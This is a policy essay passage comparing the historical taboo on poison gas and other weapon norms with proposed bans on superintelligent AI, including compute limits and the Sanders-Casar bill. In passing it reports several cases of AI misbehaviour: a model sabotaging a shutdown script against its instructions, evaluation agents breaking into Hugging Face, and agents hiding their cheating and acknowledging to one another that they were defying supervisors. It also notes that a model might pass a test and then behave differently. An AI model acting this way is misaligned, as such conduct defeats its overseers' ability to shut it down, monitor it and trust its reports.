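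After the war, chemical companies wanted protective tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive, so both exaggerated what gas would do in the next war. Their campaign backfired when opponents of gas repeated the same frightening forecasts. At the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, pushed through a ban on its first use anyway. Delegates accepted it partly because it seemed only to repeat earlier bans. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which is still in force.

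In the 1920s a respectable politician could still call gas humane. Senator David Reed complained that the Geneva Protocol would oblige Americans to blow up enemies whom they could have blinded for an hour. By the 1980s hardly any government would have made that argument. Iraq denied using gas against Iran until the last year of their war, then pleaded self-defence while claiming to support the general rule against it. Price argues in an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement* that these denials helped to confirm that using gas was aberrant.

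The taboo on poison gas did not protect everyone equally. The 1899 declaration bound its members only in wars with one another. When Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, it said that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, drew the same distinction from the other side in 1988, telling Europeans, "You are living on a civilized continent." The taboo also made other weapons look normal by comparison. Price accepts this in a post on the blog Duck of Minerva (2013) but still thinks the taboo is worth upholding.

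The ban on poison gas left civilian uses of the same chemicals legal. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, and factories use one ingredient of mustard gas to make ink. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 therefore defines a weapon partly by its purpose. It forbids a toxic chemical unless the owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and amount suited to that use. Inspectors visit ordinary factories to check. People can grasp the distinction without knowing chemistry, because releasing chlorine over a town looks nothing like disinfecting water.

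The rule against poison gas works worst where the permitted use resembles the forbidden one. Police may use tear gas, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. American forces used it widely in Vietnam, arguing that the Geneva Protocol did not cover it, and in 2024 the United States accused Russia of using it in Ukraine. In 2014, while Syria was handing over its declared chemical weapons, its helicopters began dropping chlorine, which it was allowed to keep for civilian purposes.

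### The cases compared

The table puts the five questions to each case. The answers are judgements, and the cases are not a random sample of norms.

| Case | What act is forbidden? | Can others see it? | What does restraint cost? | Who condemns it? | What happens to violators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use of nuclear weapons | Exploding one first in war | Yes, at once | Little, since the weapons still deter | Publics, allies, non-nuclear states | Unknown, with no breach since 1945 |
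| Acquiring nuclear weapons | Building or obtaining a bomb | Often, through inspections, satellites and tests | Much for a threatened country, less for a protected one | Nearly all governments | Sanctions, though North Korea kept its bombs and India won acceptance |
| Possessing nuclear weapons | Any country's ownership | Mostly | Very much for the nine owners | The ban treaty's members | Almost nothing |
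| Making cluster munitions | Production, and in some countries investment | Mostly | Little for companies with other products | Treaty members, campaigners, some investors | Several companies stopped, but production continues |
| Gene-edited babies | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Only if someone reveals it | Little for most couples | Scientists, then governments | Dismissal and prison for He Jiankui |
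| Attacks on nuclear sites | Striking an installation | Yes, but the attacker may deny it | Depends on the site's military value | The IAEA and governments, often along alliance lines | Resolutions, rarely penalties |
| Strikes on AI facilities | No agreed rule | The damage, but not the military use inside | Much if an army relies on the site | Legal scholars, few governments | Retaliation |
| Sabotage of superintelligence projects | No agreed rule | Often not | A means of stopping a rival | Hardly anyone yet | Unknown |
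| Gas | Use in war | Usually, despite denials | Little for a well-armed country | Nearly all governments | From near silence over Iraq to missile strikes on Syria |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Sinking without saving those aboard | Yes | Most of the submarine's advantage | Victims, who soon did the same | No added punishment for Dönitz |
| Bombing of cities | Attacking civilians | The damage, but not the intention | Much for air forces built to do it | Victims, who soon did the same | Bombing in return |
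| Bids for superintelligence | No agreed definition | Announcements, but not training runs | Profits and a possible lead | Campaigners, some researchers and legislators | Investors fund them |

The norms that have held best are those whose followers gave up something they could do without. The visibility of violations mattered less. Anyone could see a torpedoed liner, and it made little difference. He Jiankui could have hidden his experiment for years, yet other scientists have mostly kept to the rule he broke. The column on forbidden acts shows another pattern. People condemned a whole weapon or a single step as a category when they could name it, but argued about each instance when the offence was a way of using something ordinary.

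### Why no single moment counts as using AI

A company trains a model for weeks or months, adjusts it, lets its own staff use it, releases it to customers and starts on the next. Each model is somewhat better than the last, and most users are pleased, because it writes their code or explains their blood test. Horowitz and Kahn point out that AI's value rises gradually, and this also makes it hard to single out one release for blame. Someone who condemns the latest model has to explain why the previous one, which they may have paid to use, was acceptable.

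Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "no gas" is a simple rule, whereas "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and when. "No AI" would be equally simple, but very few people want it, so a norm against superintelligence has to allow some AI and define the limit.

Familiarity also makes stigma harder to establish. Price told BackStory that the public never got used to images of civilians choking on gas. People did get used to pictures of bombed cities, and they may struggle to see the successor to a program they talk to every day as monstrous.

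Constant use does not rule out stigma. Most adults in rich countries drive, yet in many of those countries drunk driving went from common to disgraceful within a few decades, without campaigners having to make anyone ashamed of cars. Police could enforce a limit on blood alcohol and measure it at the roadside. The figure 0.08% does not itself provoke horror, which suggests that a legal limit need not carry the stigma by itself. A limit on training computation could work the same way, backed by disapproval of recklessness. But the same amount of computation yields a better model every year, while alcohol's effect on drivers has changed little since 1980.

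### Five places to draw the line

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain. Five lines seem worth testing: a limit on training computation, a ban on AI that improves AI without human direction, a rule against declaring superintelligence as an aim, a rule against deploying AI that nobody can shut down, and the definition in the Sanders-Casar bill.

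A limit on computation is the easiest for officials to check, though the public could not see a breach. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to AI chips. The plan would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

The limit would go out of date quickly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while the Sanders-Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The two proposals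 have much the same aim, but their limits are about two years of progress apart. Scher and colleagues would keep their limit useful for longer by also restricting research on algorithms, but that would extend a rule about chips to what people may study. Their limit would also rule out training another model like OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download and which took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train.

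A ban on AI that improves AI without human direction comes closer to targeting what campaigners fear. In November Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and said that a short bill on this alone might win some Republican support, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) reported that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

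Only the laboratory would be sure to detect a breach. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress depended on the company's internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The wording would go out of date slowly, because it concerns who directs the work, not how capable the model is. But it is hard to say when human direction has ended. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported that two leading laboratories disclosed in one week of September that AI was increasingly building its next version. Anthropic estimated that month that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. A company whose model led 90% of the work could still claim human direction if somebody approved each plan. A stricter rule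 would rule out that claim, but it would also cover coding assistants and the programs for automatically tuning a model's settings that engineers have used for more than a decade.

Anyone can see a declared aim of superintelligence, and a rule against declaring one would never go out of date. It would affect little harmless work beyond that of a few boastful start-ups. But a company could pursue superintelligence without saying so, or describe its aim in other words. Forcing companies to hide the aim might still be useful, if Price's argument about Iraq is right. A company that hid its aim would be conceding that the aim was shameful, and it would find it harder to recruit and raise money. However, outsiders would know less about who was trying to build superintelligence.

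Hardly anyone would defend deploying AI that nobody can shut down. Sanders and Casar would require their new department to ensure that dangerous capabilities, including subverting shutdown commands, are removed. Outsiders can test for some breaches. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, even though its instructions were to allow the shutdown. The rule would go out of date slowly, but testers would have to keep improving their methods, because a more capable model might pass a test and behave differently afterwards.

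Restraint would be easy for companies that sell access to their models, since they want an off switch too. It would be much harder for developers who publish models for download, because they cannot turn off the copies. A strict rule would therefore forbid open release, on which many universities and small companies depend. The rule might also apply too late, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own evaluation, not in a product on sale. A company that built a superintelligence with a working switch would not break the rule.

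The Sanders-Casar definition names superintelligence directly, and federal officials with access to the models would have to judge whether a system qualified. Under the sponsors' summary, AI need only match people to count as superintelligence, while Stan describes the bill's text as covering AI that outperforms them in most domains or tasks. AI overtakes people in one field after another, so there is no obvious date on which it has overtaken them in most fields. The summary's looser wording could arguably cover general-purpose assistants already on sale.

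The bill's list of six "precursor" traits would cover even more. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and hacking is also on the list. Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to the bill, takes its best evidence from the sponsors, who said in September that today's models can automate research and hack into computers. Read literally, the bill would outlaw tools that people already use at work.

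The lines that are easiest to check, a quantity of computation or a public statement, are only loosely connected to the danger. Lines closer to the danger depend more on judgements people make inside a laboratory. Disabling or omitting a means of shutdown is probably the easiest of the five acts to stigmatise, but a norm against it would condemn carelessness without condemning the bid for superintelligence.

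### Human cloning and gas as counter-examples

Societies have condemned one use of a science while keeping the rest. Chlorine is in constant use, but using it to gas people is still considered a disgrace. Scottish scientists announced the birth of the cloned sheep Dolly in February 1997. Within two weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans, and the following January the Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature. Companies now clone cattle, horses and pets, and Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. On this argument, campaigners need only single out superintelligence, as others did human cloning, and people can go on using AI all day.

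The argument is right that constant use of a technology does not settle whether one use of it can be stigmatised. But the forbidden uses of cloning and gas had results that were easy to tell apart from those of the permitted uses. A cloned child is plainly different from a cloned cow. A superintelligence would be another model, trained in the same buildings by the same people as the permitted ones, and its makers might not know what they had built until they ran it. Demand for the forbidden uses was also low, because few people wanted a cloned child and generals could use explosives instead of gas. By contrast, some of the richest companies in the world want superintelligence.

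The stigma against gas also drew on an older prohibition. Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, finds that the norm against chemical and biological weapons builds on a taboo against poison, which military manuals invoked to distinguish soldiers from criminals. Moon connects that taboo with treachery and invisibility. AI has stories such as *Frankenstein*, but they never constrained an army. Deceit may be a better foundation for a stigma against AI, because people may find it easier to abhor a machine that deceives its makers than one that is merely too capable. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to hide their cheating and had acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors.

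Both bans also came before an industry had grown up around the forbidden use. Superintelligence is still where gas was in 1899 in that nobody has built it. Even a weak declaration may therefore be worth having, because later negotiators could present a stricter rule as a restatement of it, as they did at Washington and Geneva. Executives who keep telling the public how powerful and dangerous their technology will become may be helping their opponents, as the chemical lobby did. But the delegates of 1899 gave up gas shells because they expected them to matter very little, whereas the governments and companies closest to superintelligence expect it to matter enormously and will want much more in return for giving it up.
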